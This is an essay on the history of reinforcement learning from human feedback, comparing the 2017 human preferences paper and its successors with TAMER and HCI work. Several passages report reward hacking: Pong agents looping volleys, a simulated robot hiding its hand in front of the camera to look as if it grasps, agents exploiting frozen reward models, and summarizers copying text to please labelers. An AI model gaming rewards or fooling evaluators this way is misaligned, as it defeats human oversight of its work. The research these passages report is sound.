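The agents also learned behaviors for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300.

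According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip agent went through about 70 hours of simulated practice while the person gave feedback. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the robot trained with it flipped less elegantly than the one trained from feedback. This is one informal comparison, but it illustrates why the method might be useful, since it is easier to recognise a good backflip than to describe one in terms of joint speeds.

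These behaviours are weaker evidence that non-experts can teach such agents. According to the human preferences paper, its authors gave the feedback for all three new behaviours. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) nevertheless included new behaviours such as the backflip when they wrote, in *Learning through human feedback*, that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough. The contractors, who knew nothing about the algorithm, worked only on the standard tasks, and an author replaced them on two of the eight robotics tasks for lack of time.

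The contractors also applied someone else's standard instead of their own preferences, much as hired labellers do. For the one-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told them to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. Atari contractors had to play the game for five minutes and then follow a list of good and bad events. In Crayons, the designer who paints corrections decides what counts as a mistake. Among the 2017 experiments, only those in which the researchers taught new behaviour were much like this.

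### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablation studies, removing or changing one part of the system at a time and training it again. They used only synthetic answers in these studies.

The most important change was to collect all the answers at the start, from an untrained policy. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised that part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

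Leike and colleagues explained the failure as a form of reward hacking. After the feedback stops, the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations that nobody has judged. If the reward model overestimates how good they are, the agent learns to seek them out. With continuing feedback, a person would soon see clips of the endless volley and could prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The version that failed collected a batch of labels before any learning happened, and Knox's 2013 course had excluded such systems from interactive machine learning. In these experiments, then, good results required feedback during learning, the feature that separates interactive learning from ordinary data collection.

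The other changes had less consistent effects:

- **Choosing questions by disagreement:** On some tasks, the agent learned better when the program picked its questions at random. Christiano's team called their rule a crude approximation.
- **Clips instead of single frames:** On the robotics tasks, the agents would have needed many more comparisons to learn as much from single frames.
- **Comparisons instead of scores:** On the robotics tasks, a model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so widely in size. On Atari, where the program had already cut the rewards down to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither was consistently better.

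The last of these tests used perfectly accurate scores, so it does not measure whether people compare better than they score. The evidence on people is informal. Christiano and colleagues wrote that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and that this was their main reason for using comparisons. Christiano had already argued for comparisons in his essays, so this part of the design most likely came from him, with some confirmation from trying it out.

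The team also chose the clip length by experiment. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. The paper describes this in only a few sentences. An HCI researcher might have done the same experiment, and would probably have reported it in more detail.

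### The stated sources

Christiano and colleagues named an earlier source for most parts of their method and described how their version differed. They named no source for three parts in the table, all of which resemble interactive machine learning.

| Part of the method | Stated source | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from choices and training a policy on it | Akrour and colleagues, 2012, and Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Neural networks replaced linear scores, and short clips replaced whole demonstrations |
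| Comparing pairs of short clips | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Clips started from different states, and real people judged them |
| Asking where the reward model is uncertain | Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Disagreement within an ensemble replaced a Gaussian process |
| Turning rewards into probabilities of choice | Bradley and Terry; Luce; Shepard | An allowance for random answers |
| Training the policy | Mnih and colleagues; Schulman and colleagues | Almost nothing |
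| Collecting feedback throughout training | None | |
| Teachers without expertise | None | |
| Changing the display to help people judge | None | |

Christiano and colleagues described their formula as a special case of a rule named after Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, psychologists who studied how people choose and how they confuse similar things. Akrour and colleagues had discussed the same rule in 2014, also under both names, so the 2017 team may have picked up the reference there. It could just as well have come from psychology or statistics.

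The allowance for random answers probably did not come from Akrour's group. In their 2014 model, a person never errs when one option is much better than the other, whereas the 2017 team assumed that people make some mistakes no matter how obvious the answer is.

The smallest debt the paper acknowledges is for its method of choosing questions. Christiano and colleagues called their rule "similar" to the one Daniel's group used, and wrote that it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be. They cited two sources for that idea: Akrour's 2012 paper and the paper that Leike had written with Krueger for the interactive learning workshop in Barcelona. The discussion of the method therefore does cite a paper from that workshop, but as a direction for future work.

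### Resemblances to interactive learning

Earlier papers on preferences already collected feedback throughout training, which looks like the 2017 paper's strongest inheritance from interactive machine learning. Akrour and colleagues had built APRIL around repeated rankings by the expert. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, had a robot learn its policy and its reward model together while it asked a person for ratings. Christiano had also recognised in his essays that people would have to keep judging a program as its answers changed.

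The idea of a teacher without technical skill could also have come from outside HCI. Akrour's group had already asked their expert only to rank behaviour, and their 2014 paper allowed for users who make mistakes. TAMER, which the 2017 team cited, was another possible source, since some of its trainers could not program.

The 2014 paper also makes it hard to separate preference learning neatly from interactive learning. Akrour and colleagues placed their own work, Wilson's work with clips and TAMER in a single trend, which they called "Interactive Learning and Optimization" and traced back to Brochu's design tools. Christiano's team therefore took their basic approach from researchers who considered themselves part of an interactive field. That field overlapped with the broad HCI tradition but did not include tools like Crayons.

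The third resemblance is in the display. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Changing an interface so that users can see what they need to is ordinary HCI work, but the researchers presented the episode as an agent tricking its evaluators. A team could easily think of adding the lines after watching the videos.

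Their plans for better feedback also resembled older interactive tools. In an interview for The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei suggested that people might give feedback in words or point to the parts of the screen that represented good behaviour. Users of Crayons had been marking parts of an image since 2003. Amodei favoured such feedback because, he said, it would carry more information in less time. The same concern with scarce human effort ran through *Concrete Problems*.

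Giving feedback was less interactive than the algorithm itself. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and several might work on the same agent. Their instructions did not explain how their answers would affect it. In the narrow tradition, users see what a correction did before deciding what to do next, whereas the contractors saw only another pair of clips, which might or might not have come from a better policy.

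This arrangement also caused some of the difficulties in the results. Christiano and colleagues attributed one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. On Atari, they suspected that contractors disagreed and worked at uneven rates, so that too many answers covered the same stage of training. They hoped to fix this by improving the pipeline for outsourcing labels. The paper does not discuss what the contractors understood about the agent or whether they got bored, which researchers who study human teachers might also have asked.

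OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes the software that the company later released for other researchers. The software's three main components were a reward model that could work with any agent, an example agent, and a web page where people could compare clips. The announcement includes no findings about how people used the page.

### The reference list

The preprint's reference list has 45 entries, 41 of which the conference version also cites. The works fall into seven groups by subject, though a few could go in more than one.

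| Subject | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from preferences or ratings | 12 | 12 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, test environments and software | 9 | 9 |
| Demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning and related methods | 7 | 6 |
| Agents trained by live human feedback | 5 | 3 |
| Interactive evolution and design tools | 4 | 4 |
| Models of choice and ranking | 4 | 3 |
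| AI safety | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 41 |

Christiano and colleagues cite only two papers from HCI conferences, Secretan's Picbreeder paper (CHI) and Knox and Stone's 2013 paper (IUI). Neither is about a tool for training classifiers. Christiano and colleagues do not cite Fails and Olsen, *Power to the People* or any other work by Amershi.

The narrow HCI tradition is therefore absent from the references. The closest reference is probably a 2006 paper by Machwe and Parmee on adding machine learning to an interactive design program, but it appeared at an engineering design conference. The 2017 paper cites it alongside Picbreeder, Brochu's animation tool and a program for breeding Super Mario behaviours, in half a sentence about using human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Nothing in the rest of the paper suggests that these four had more than a minor influence.

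The preprint cites five works from the wide tradition, the earliest from 2009. Three are by Knox, alone or with Stone, and the others are Pilarski's work on an artificial arm and COACH. It cites neither Cobot nor the experiments of Thomaz and Breazeal, on which TAMER's designers had drawn. The team seems to have known this line of work through its recent algorithms rather than through the earlier studies of how people teach. Those studies may still have influenced the team, but it would be surprising if the team had relied on them without citing them, since the reference list includes an entry from a 2006 design conference.

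### What the two versions say about TAMER

In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues group TAMER with COACH and Pilarski's arm as experiments that used real human feedback but had algorithms "less similar" to their own. They say TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired policy fairly quickly.

In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues give TAMER its own paragraph. They no longer call it less similar, and they name three differences: it learns from ratings instead of comparisons, its trainer watches the agent as it acts, and its tasks take far less time to learn. They drop the citations to COACH and the 2009 TAMER paper, and move Pilarski's arm paper to a general list of work on human ratings and rankings.

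In the later account, TAMER looks more like the 2017 method. All three differences concern the kind of feedback, how people give it, or the difficulty of the task, rather than the basic plan of learning a reward function from people and training a policy on it. Knox and Stone had carried out that plan in the 2013 paper that both versions cite. A reader of the conference version could reasonably conclude that TAMER was an earlier solution to the same problem.

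However, neither version states a debt to TAMER. The authors used "follows" for Akrour and Wilson but "also" for TAMER, which acknowledges a resemblance without implying anything about where their own idea came from. The revision may reflect a fairer reading of Knox's work, or only the need to save space. The reviewers probably did not prompt it, because none of the three published reviews mentions TAMER.

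### Reviewers, readers and subject categories

Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought it was a small step beyond earlier work. One called it a trivial extension of existing methods for learning from preferences. The other hesitated to accept it because the method was too close to preference-based reinforcement learning, citing a 2016 paper by Wirth and others as an example. The reviewers thus agreed with Christiano and colleagues about which earlier work was closest to the method. However, they were reviewing for a machine learning conference, so they were also more likely to know that literature than work in human-computer interaction.

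The first reviewer, who was more enthusiastic, suspected that people's choices might reflect the long-term value of a situation and not just the reward within the clip. Knox and Stone had built TAMER on the same observation about trainers. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw happen, which would have discouraged them from considering long-term value but not necessarily prevented it.

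Christiano and colleagues listed the paper on arXiv under machine learning, artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction (HCI). The HCI label suggests that they thought people in that field might want to read it, but it is poor evidence that they had read much HCI themselves. The keywords for their poster on the conference website were robotics, reinforcement learning, decision and control, game playing, and ranking and preference learning, with no reference to HCI.

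The public announcements presented the work as AI safety research. Leike and colleagues mentioned no earlier system that learned from people, and recommended *Concrete Problems* for more background. OpenAI acknowledged that others had explored machine learning with human feedback, and linked to earlier work without naming it in the text.

In the acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thanked nine people for reading drafts: Jack Clark, Owain Evans, Andrej Karpathy, Victoria Krakovna, Igor Mordatch, Pedro Ortega, Laurent Orseau, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot. None was known for work in the narrow HCI tradition. Piot and Pietquin had worked together on the paper about learning rewards from an expert's scores.

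Evans and Pietquin both had links to the Barcelona workshop, so either could have suggested references or corrected the description of earlier work. But the method already existed by the time they had a draft to read, so their help would be a better explanation for some of the citations than for the algorithm.

The authors also thanked four contractors by name, and others they did not name, for providing the data that trained the agents. In a typical HCI study, the contractors would have been participants, and the researchers would have reported what these participants did and found difficult.

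## What the successors took and whom they credited, 2017 to 2026

After the 2017 human preferences paper, two groups developed the use of learned rewards in deep learning. One extended TAMER and kept its live trainer, who watches the agent and reacts as it plays. The other, at OpenAI and DeepMind, included several people who wrote the 2017 paper, and it applied that paper's method to harder games and then to language models. The second group cited the first in 2018 but had stopped by 2019, when it turned to language.

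### Deep TAMER

Three months after the human preferences paper, Warnell and colleagues published Deep TAMER. It clearly descends from TAMER, since Peter Stone co-wrote both papers and Deep TAMER sets out to extend the earlier work.

The original TAMER usually predicted approval with a weighted sum of features, which is too simple a model to learn from raw pixels. Warnell and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network but had too little feedback to train it. Two successive screens of the Atari game Bowling contain 51,200 numbers, and a trainer gives only about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes.

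They therefore began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the two screens into 100 numbers and then reconstructs the screens from those numbers. It learned from screens of random play, so it needed no trainer. Only a small network, which turned the 100 numbers into predicted approval, had to learn from the person. They also stored every signal and trained on the stored signals every ten steps, while new ones arrived about once every 25 steps.

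Deep TAMER also measures its errors differently. Suppose a trainer presses "good" (*h* = +1), and one recent action gets 75% of the credit and another gets 25%. If the model predicts 1.2 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, the weighted sum is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. This matches the feedback, so the original TAMER would change nothing. Deep TAMER compares each action with the feedback separately and tries to reduce

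*w*(*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*)²,

where *w* is the action's share of the credit. It would lower the first prediction and raise the second, on the assumption that the trainer meant the praise for each action and not for their sum.

Nine people practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a Bowling agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same game screens. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods also failed within 15 minutes, and published results show them still playing badly after 50 to 100 million steps.

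Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell before they responded, two to four seconds after the decisive move. Warnell and colleagues spread the credit for each signal evenly over the period from 0.2 to 4 seconds before it, which worked better than a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested in 2009. TAMER's designers had studied the same habit in simpler tasks, so the deep learning system directly used an earlier finding about human teachers. The experiment covered only one game, though, and Bowling suits human feedback unusually well because the game's own rewards are rare.

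Warnell and colleagues reported that Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps of play and an ordinary laptop, whereas the 2017 method from Christiano's team needed about 10 million steps in a simulator that kept running while people gave feedback. Needing fewer steps is a large advantage for a robot, which can't practise for millions of steps while it waits for feedback. It matters much less for a language model, which can produce any number of answers while nobody is watching. This is probably one reason Deep TAMER had little visible effect on later work with language models.

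### Demonstrations and a research agenda, 2018

The most direct continuation of the 2017 paper was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Three of its six authors, Leike, Legg and Amodei, had worked on the earlier paper, which the team called the "direct predecessor" of their own. They added demonstrations because a person's choices between clips convey only a few hundred bits an hour, and an agent that explores at random may never do anything worth choosing. The agent first imitated an expert player, then learned from comparisons as before.

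This combination beat pure imitation in most of the nine games and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone achieved nothing.

The imitation method came from Todd Hester and his colleagues at DeepMind. Hester had been in Stone's group, where TAMER was developed, and he contributed part of an early successor to the 2017 paper. But that part was a way to learn from demonstrations, so it doesn't show that he also brought TAMER's use of approval.

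Ibarz and colleagues dropped the inherited rule of asking people about clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, because it did no better than picking clips at random and slowed down the updates.

They also confirmed the value of the 2017 method's most interactive feature, the human feedback that continues while the agent trains. When they froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit loopholes in three of the nine games. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its real score fell. They found no persistent reward hacking when the feedback continued.

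Ibarz and colleagues used the live-feedback literature to explain a disappointing result. Human annotators often preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful, but this created "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues noted that MacGlashan's group, which designed COACH, had already argued that people are bad at this kind of shaping. They used this argument to interpret their results after the fact, so it probably had little effect on their design.

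Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a general plan for alignment. Their approach, which they called "reward modeling", uses a reward model to learn what to achieve and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. They also proposed applying the method repeatedly, so that agents trained on easy tasks would help people judge the next agent's work on tasks too complex for anyone to evaluate alone.

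Leike and colleagues' paper has the fullest discussion of live human feedback in this line of work. It sorts earlier methods by what the person provides, and lists TAMER, COACH and *Policy Shaping* beside the preference methods of Akrour's group. A separate section covers TAMER and COACH as "myopic" methods, in which the agent seeks approval only for its next step. Leike and colleagues thought that such agents might be safer because they have no reason to make long-term plans, but that the person would have to work out which actions will lead to good results later.

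That description fits the original TAMER but not Knox and Stone's 2013 paper, whose agents pursued long-term reward. Christiano and colleagues cited that paper in 2017, but neither of the 2018 papers does. Ibarz and colleagues even describe Deep TAMER as using feedback to train the policy "directly (instead of the reward function)", although Warnell and colleagues call their own network a deep reward model. Within about a year, the successors had stopped mentioning the part of Knox's work that most resembles RLHF.

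### Language models and a slower loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were the first of the successors to train a language model this way, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from GPT-2, which had already learned to continue text from the web. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a passage, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-2 to score well on the reward model. On tasks that called for cheerful or vividly descriptive writing, people preferred the text of a model trained with 5,000 choices to the original's 86% of the time.

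Ziegler and colleagues made their reward model by adding a new final layer to GPT-2, which had already learned a good deal about language before it was trained on human judgments. Deep TAMER's autoencoder had likewise learned to represent the Bowling screen before the trainer gave any feedback. Both teams used pretraining to make up for scarce feedback, but Ziegler and colleagues took the technique from earlier language models, not from Deep TAMER.

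Summaries were harder. After 60,000 labels, the models were copying whole sentences from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers". Labelers preferred these copied summaries even to ones written by people. Some labelers apparently judged accuracy by checking whether a sentence appeared in the article, which is quick to do. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers chose the same option as the researchers 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

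This was a finding about how people behave when a system asks them for judgments, a subject Thomaz, Breazeal and Cakmak had studied for years. Ziegler and colleagues treated it as a data quality problem. They had collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times, which made the software fragile and made it hard to catch bad labelers in time. For the Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time, but on the style tasks, labels collected before training worked just as well.

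One accident showed that the labelers had no way to stop the training. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. Because the labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned overnight to write nothing else, in fluent English. The labelers could have noticed, but the researchers were asleep. Ziegler and colleagues suggested something like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production. A Crayons user would not have needed one, since the person who corrects the classifier also decides when to stop.

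In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) moved to collecting comparisons in large batches, training the model after each batch. They also trained the labelers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The resulting models no longer depended on copying. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

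Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same procedure to almost any written request. Their system, InstructGPT, first imitated answers written by about 40 contractors and then learned from the contractors' rankings of its outputs. Labelers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle of ranking and training could run continuously, but most of their rankings were of outputs from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

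Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that feedback had to continue during training, but five years later InstructGPT, the best-known application of their method, collected little feedback during training. InstructGPT barely counted as interactive machine learning by the test in Knox's 2013 course, which excluded systems that gather labels before learning begins.

Some of the interaction soon returned in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the better reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers at Anthropic retrained the models about once a week and had the workers talk to the new versions, which considerably improved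 both the data and the chatbot. They let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, whereas the 2017 contractors had followed a list of good and bad events.

A worker in this arrangement would eventually interact with a model trained on their choices, along with the choices of more than a hundred other workers. The delay could be as long as a week, far longer than the one to three seconds Fails and Olsen had allowed. The paper by Bai and colleagues does not trace the weekly cycle to interactive machine learning, and the 2017 experiments had already given a good reason for it.

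### What the reference lists contain

The table shows whether each of the six papers cites the human preferences paper and five landmarks of interactive learning. Citing any of Knox's work on TAMER counts as citing TAMER, and the last two columns represent the narrow HCI tradition.

| Paper | Human preferences paper | TAMER | COACH | Thomaz and Breazeal | Fails and Olsen | Amershi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
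| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The narrow tradition is missing throughout, as it was in 2017, and the wide tradition disappears with the move to language. The language researchers mostly cited the previous step and left out the steps before it. Their omissions were not limited to HCI, since the four language papers also don't cite Akrour's or Daniel's group, two of the sources the 2017 team said it had worked from.

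The last row best shows that a missing citation doesn't rule out influence. Bai and colleagues did not cite the human preferences paper, although they used reward models trained on comparisons and two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written that paper. The missing citations to TAMER therefore can't show that TAMER had no influence, but anyone who claims it had some needs other evidence.

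Papers with overlapping authors give different origins for the method. Ouyang and colleagues, who included Christiano and Leike, wrote that RLHF was "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, and cited the papers of 2017 and 2018. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues, with Christiano as team lead, had traced their reward modeling to "learning to rank", in which search engines learn to order results from people's ratings or clicks. They mentioned the 2017 paper only as a related line of research on agents. Both accounts are defensible, since a reward model for summaries is mathematically very close to a ranking function for search results, and the choice of origin probably depended on the intended readers.

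Ziegler and colleagues came closest to acknowledging the older work. They wrote that there was "a long history of work learning such models from humans through interaction", but cited nothing earlier than 2017 for it.

They also mentioned an interactive summarizer, built by Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych, that learned a reward from a user's preferences, one article at a time. The same three researchers helped Florian Böhm train a general summarizer on a reward learned from human ratings, in a 2019 paper that appeared at about the same time as Ziegler's. Stiennon and colleagues said they followed both papers. A group that built interactive tools for end users is therefore among the stated sources of RLHF for language. But the group worked in natural language processing, and by 2019 the 2017 method was already well known, so its influence came late and can't be the missing link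 to Crayons.

### The penalty for moving away from the original model

The most important part that the language researchers added to the 2017 method is a penalty. Without it, a model can earn a high predicted reward with text that no longer makes sense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*)/ρ(*y*|*x*)],

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's text and *r* the reward model's score. The original model gives the text a probability of ρ(*y*|*x*), and the model in training gives it π(*y*|*x*). If training has made a text ten times as likely as it used to be, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the texts that the new model writes is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

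The best possible policy under this formula has a simple form. Let

π\*(*y*|*x*) = ρ(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)/*Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the average of *R* gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) draws out the consequence in its title. The original model acts as a prior belief about what to write, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it.

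Suppose the original model gives a dull reply 80% of the time and a cheerful one 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for dull and 1 for cheerful. The best policy gives the cheerful reply 29% of the time with β = 2, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. With a small β, the policy depends almost completely on the reward model, which is dangerous if the reward model is wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps the text within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also helped define the style tasks, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

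The second reason connects the penalty with interactive learning. A frozen reward model is easiest to exploit in situations that nobody has judged, and the penalty makes those situations harder to reach. This probably helped language researchers manage with slower feedback, although nobody measured how much of a live annotator's work it replaced. Even with the penalty, a chatbot can still exploit the reward model. When Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot against one reward model and checked it with another, the two scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples.

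#### Control theory or HCI

Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to two papers by Natasha Jaques and others, from 2017 and 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues credited it to the 2019 paper. Jaques was a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, where Breazeal had run the experiments with Sophie's Kitchen and Knox had worked after his doctorate. Rosalind Picard, who founded the Media Lab's research group on computers and emotion, was a co-author of the 2019 paper. Judging by these connections alone, the penalty, a central part of RLHF, may have come from HCI.

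The 2017 paper, *Sequence Tutor: Conservative Fine-Tuning of Sequence Generation Models with KL-control*, draws on a different source, KL-control. This is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal while minimizing a penalty. In KL-control, the penalty is how far the controlled system departs from what it would have done by itself. Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov had worked out much of the theory in the mid-2000s. Jaques and her colleagues, who included Douglas Eck of Google, treated a trained network as the uncontrolled system and used reinforcement learning to steer it.

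They applied the method to melodies, with a reward based on rules of music theory. No person judged the output, so the penalty can't have come from a study of how people teach machines. The penalty was meant to stop the network from forgetting what it had learned from real music while it learned to follow the rules.

Human feedback first appeared in the second paper, where Jaques and others used the same approach to train chatbots on preferences that users revealed implicitly in conversation. Learning from users' reactions without asking them for ratings is close to the interests of Picard's group and of HCI generally. This paper may well have helped OpenAI's researchers see that the penalty would suit human feedback. But they also cited the 2017 version, and they already used training algorithms that limit how far each update can move a policy, measured in much the same way. The penalty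 reached RLHF through a researcher from a laboratory with interests close to HCI, but the idea came from control theory.

Ziegler and colleagues even borrowed a second device from control engineering. Because the same β could lead to very different amounts of drift, they sometimes chose a target divergence and adjusted β to hold it there, as a thermostat adjusts heating:

β ← β(1 + 0.1*e*),

where *e* is the relative error, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 8 and the divergence has reached 12, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%.

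### How later histories assign credit

Histories of RLHF written after it became famous start in different places. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins its account of earlier work with TAMER, followed by COACH and then *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). This is mainly a sequence of similar methods rather than a line of descent. The 2017 paper named Akrour and Wilson as its closest models.

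Kaufmann and colleagues place RLHF at the intersection of AI and HCI, but they trace it to the other line, preference-based reinforcement learning. This fits the influences acknowledged in 2017 better than Lambert's order does. It also suits their background, since one of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, co-wrote the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues.

Lambert had given a third account in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), written with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick. They traced the method's assumptions to economics, philosophy and control theory. Training on a reward model assumes that a single number can represent how much a person likes something. Philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham and the economists who developed utility theory had argued over that idea long before anyone used it to train a computer. TAMER's designers made the same assumption, so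 this history is common to the HCI and machine learning branches and gives no reason to favor one over the other.

The same author gave two quite different origins within two years. The two are compatible, because one is a history of techniques and the other a history of ideas about preference. None of the three accounts is an attempt to establish who learned what from whom, so they are better evidence of how researchers see their field today than of how the method came about in 2017.

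Knox and Stone, who designed TAMER, later turned to RLHF, the method that had overtaken it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), they and their colleagues questioned the formula that adds up the rewards in each clip. They proposed that people choose the clip with less *regret*, meaning less departure from the best possible behaviour, and found that this predicted real people's choices better. For example, a person may prefer a clip of a car driving steadily towards its destination to one of a car that starts closer but turns away, because the first car makes better decisions, even if both clips earn the same reward. One of the 2017 reviewers had suspected something similar, and Wilson's 2012 model had assumed it. Knox and Stone had long been concerned with what a trainer means by a signal, and the paper applied that concern to RLHF.

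HCI researchers were moving in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues had noted that labelers could give feedback in many ways, and had called designing interfaces for this "an interesting human-computer interaction problem". Yannick Metz and colleagues, several of whom specialise in interactive visualisation, took up that problem in *RLHF-Blender* (2023). Their software lets researchers combine comparisons with ratings, demonstrations and corrections, and study how people use each. Their *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classified kinds of feedback by what they require of the person and the interface as well as the learning algorithm. Amershi, Cakmak, Knox and Kulesza had called for much the same kind of study in 2014, three years before the human preferences paper.

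## Would the method have developed the same way without the HCI tradition?

One way to test whether the 2017 method depended on HCI is to imagine history with only the HCI tradition removed and ask what researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind would still have had to work with. The narrowest version removes only the tradition of tools like Crayons. A broader version also removes agents and robots trained by live human feedback, including TAMER. The broadest also removes interactive evolution, Brochu's design tools and research on spoken dialogue.

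Each time we remove something from the history, the method might never have appeared, or might have appeared later or in a different form. "The method" here means a deep network that learns a reward from people's judgments, and a policy that trains on that reward while new judgments keep coming in. A version built on ratings instead of comparisons would count as a different form. The percentages below are rough estimates based on the evidence, not figures from any study.

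### Parallel work in search, translation and robotics

The strongest argument for independence is that researchers in several other fields built parts of the method for their own purposes. The earliest close parallel comes from web search. In 2005 Chris Burges and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published RankNet, a neural network that gives each web page a score for a given query. If two pages have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability that the first should rank above the second is

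P = 1/(1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and RankNet minimises the same kind of loss as the 2017 reward model. If two pages score 2 and 1, the probability that the first should rank higher is 0.73, the same as the probability that a person prefers the first of two clips with total rewards of 2 and 1. Human judges had graded the pages in the training data for relevance to a query. Machine learning researchers were therefore already training a neural network on pairs derived from human judgments twelve years before the human preferences paper.

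However, RankNet ranked existing pages for a search engine and had no policy. A policy produces new behaviour and can find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Nobody could have learned from RankNet that people therefore need to keep judging while the policy trains.

Machine translation researchers worked on the other half of the problem, improving a system with scores for its own output. In *bandit structured prediction*, the system produces one translation and receives a score for it. It never sees a correct translation or the score a different one would have received. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where players find out only what their chosen machine pays. Researchers often chose this approach because rating a translation takes less work than writing one.

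The translation work began before the human preferences paper. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) cites two papers on the problem from 2015, and Artem Sokolov and others published more in 2016. But all the earlier work that the 2017 team knew of assumed that the score was exactly what the system should maximise. Human ratings don't fit that assumption, because a rater may, for example, think everything the system produces is poor. The team therefore studied records of real human evaluations, built models of how such ratings go wrong, and used the models to distort automatically computed scores. They then tested how well reinforcement learning worked with the distorted scores.

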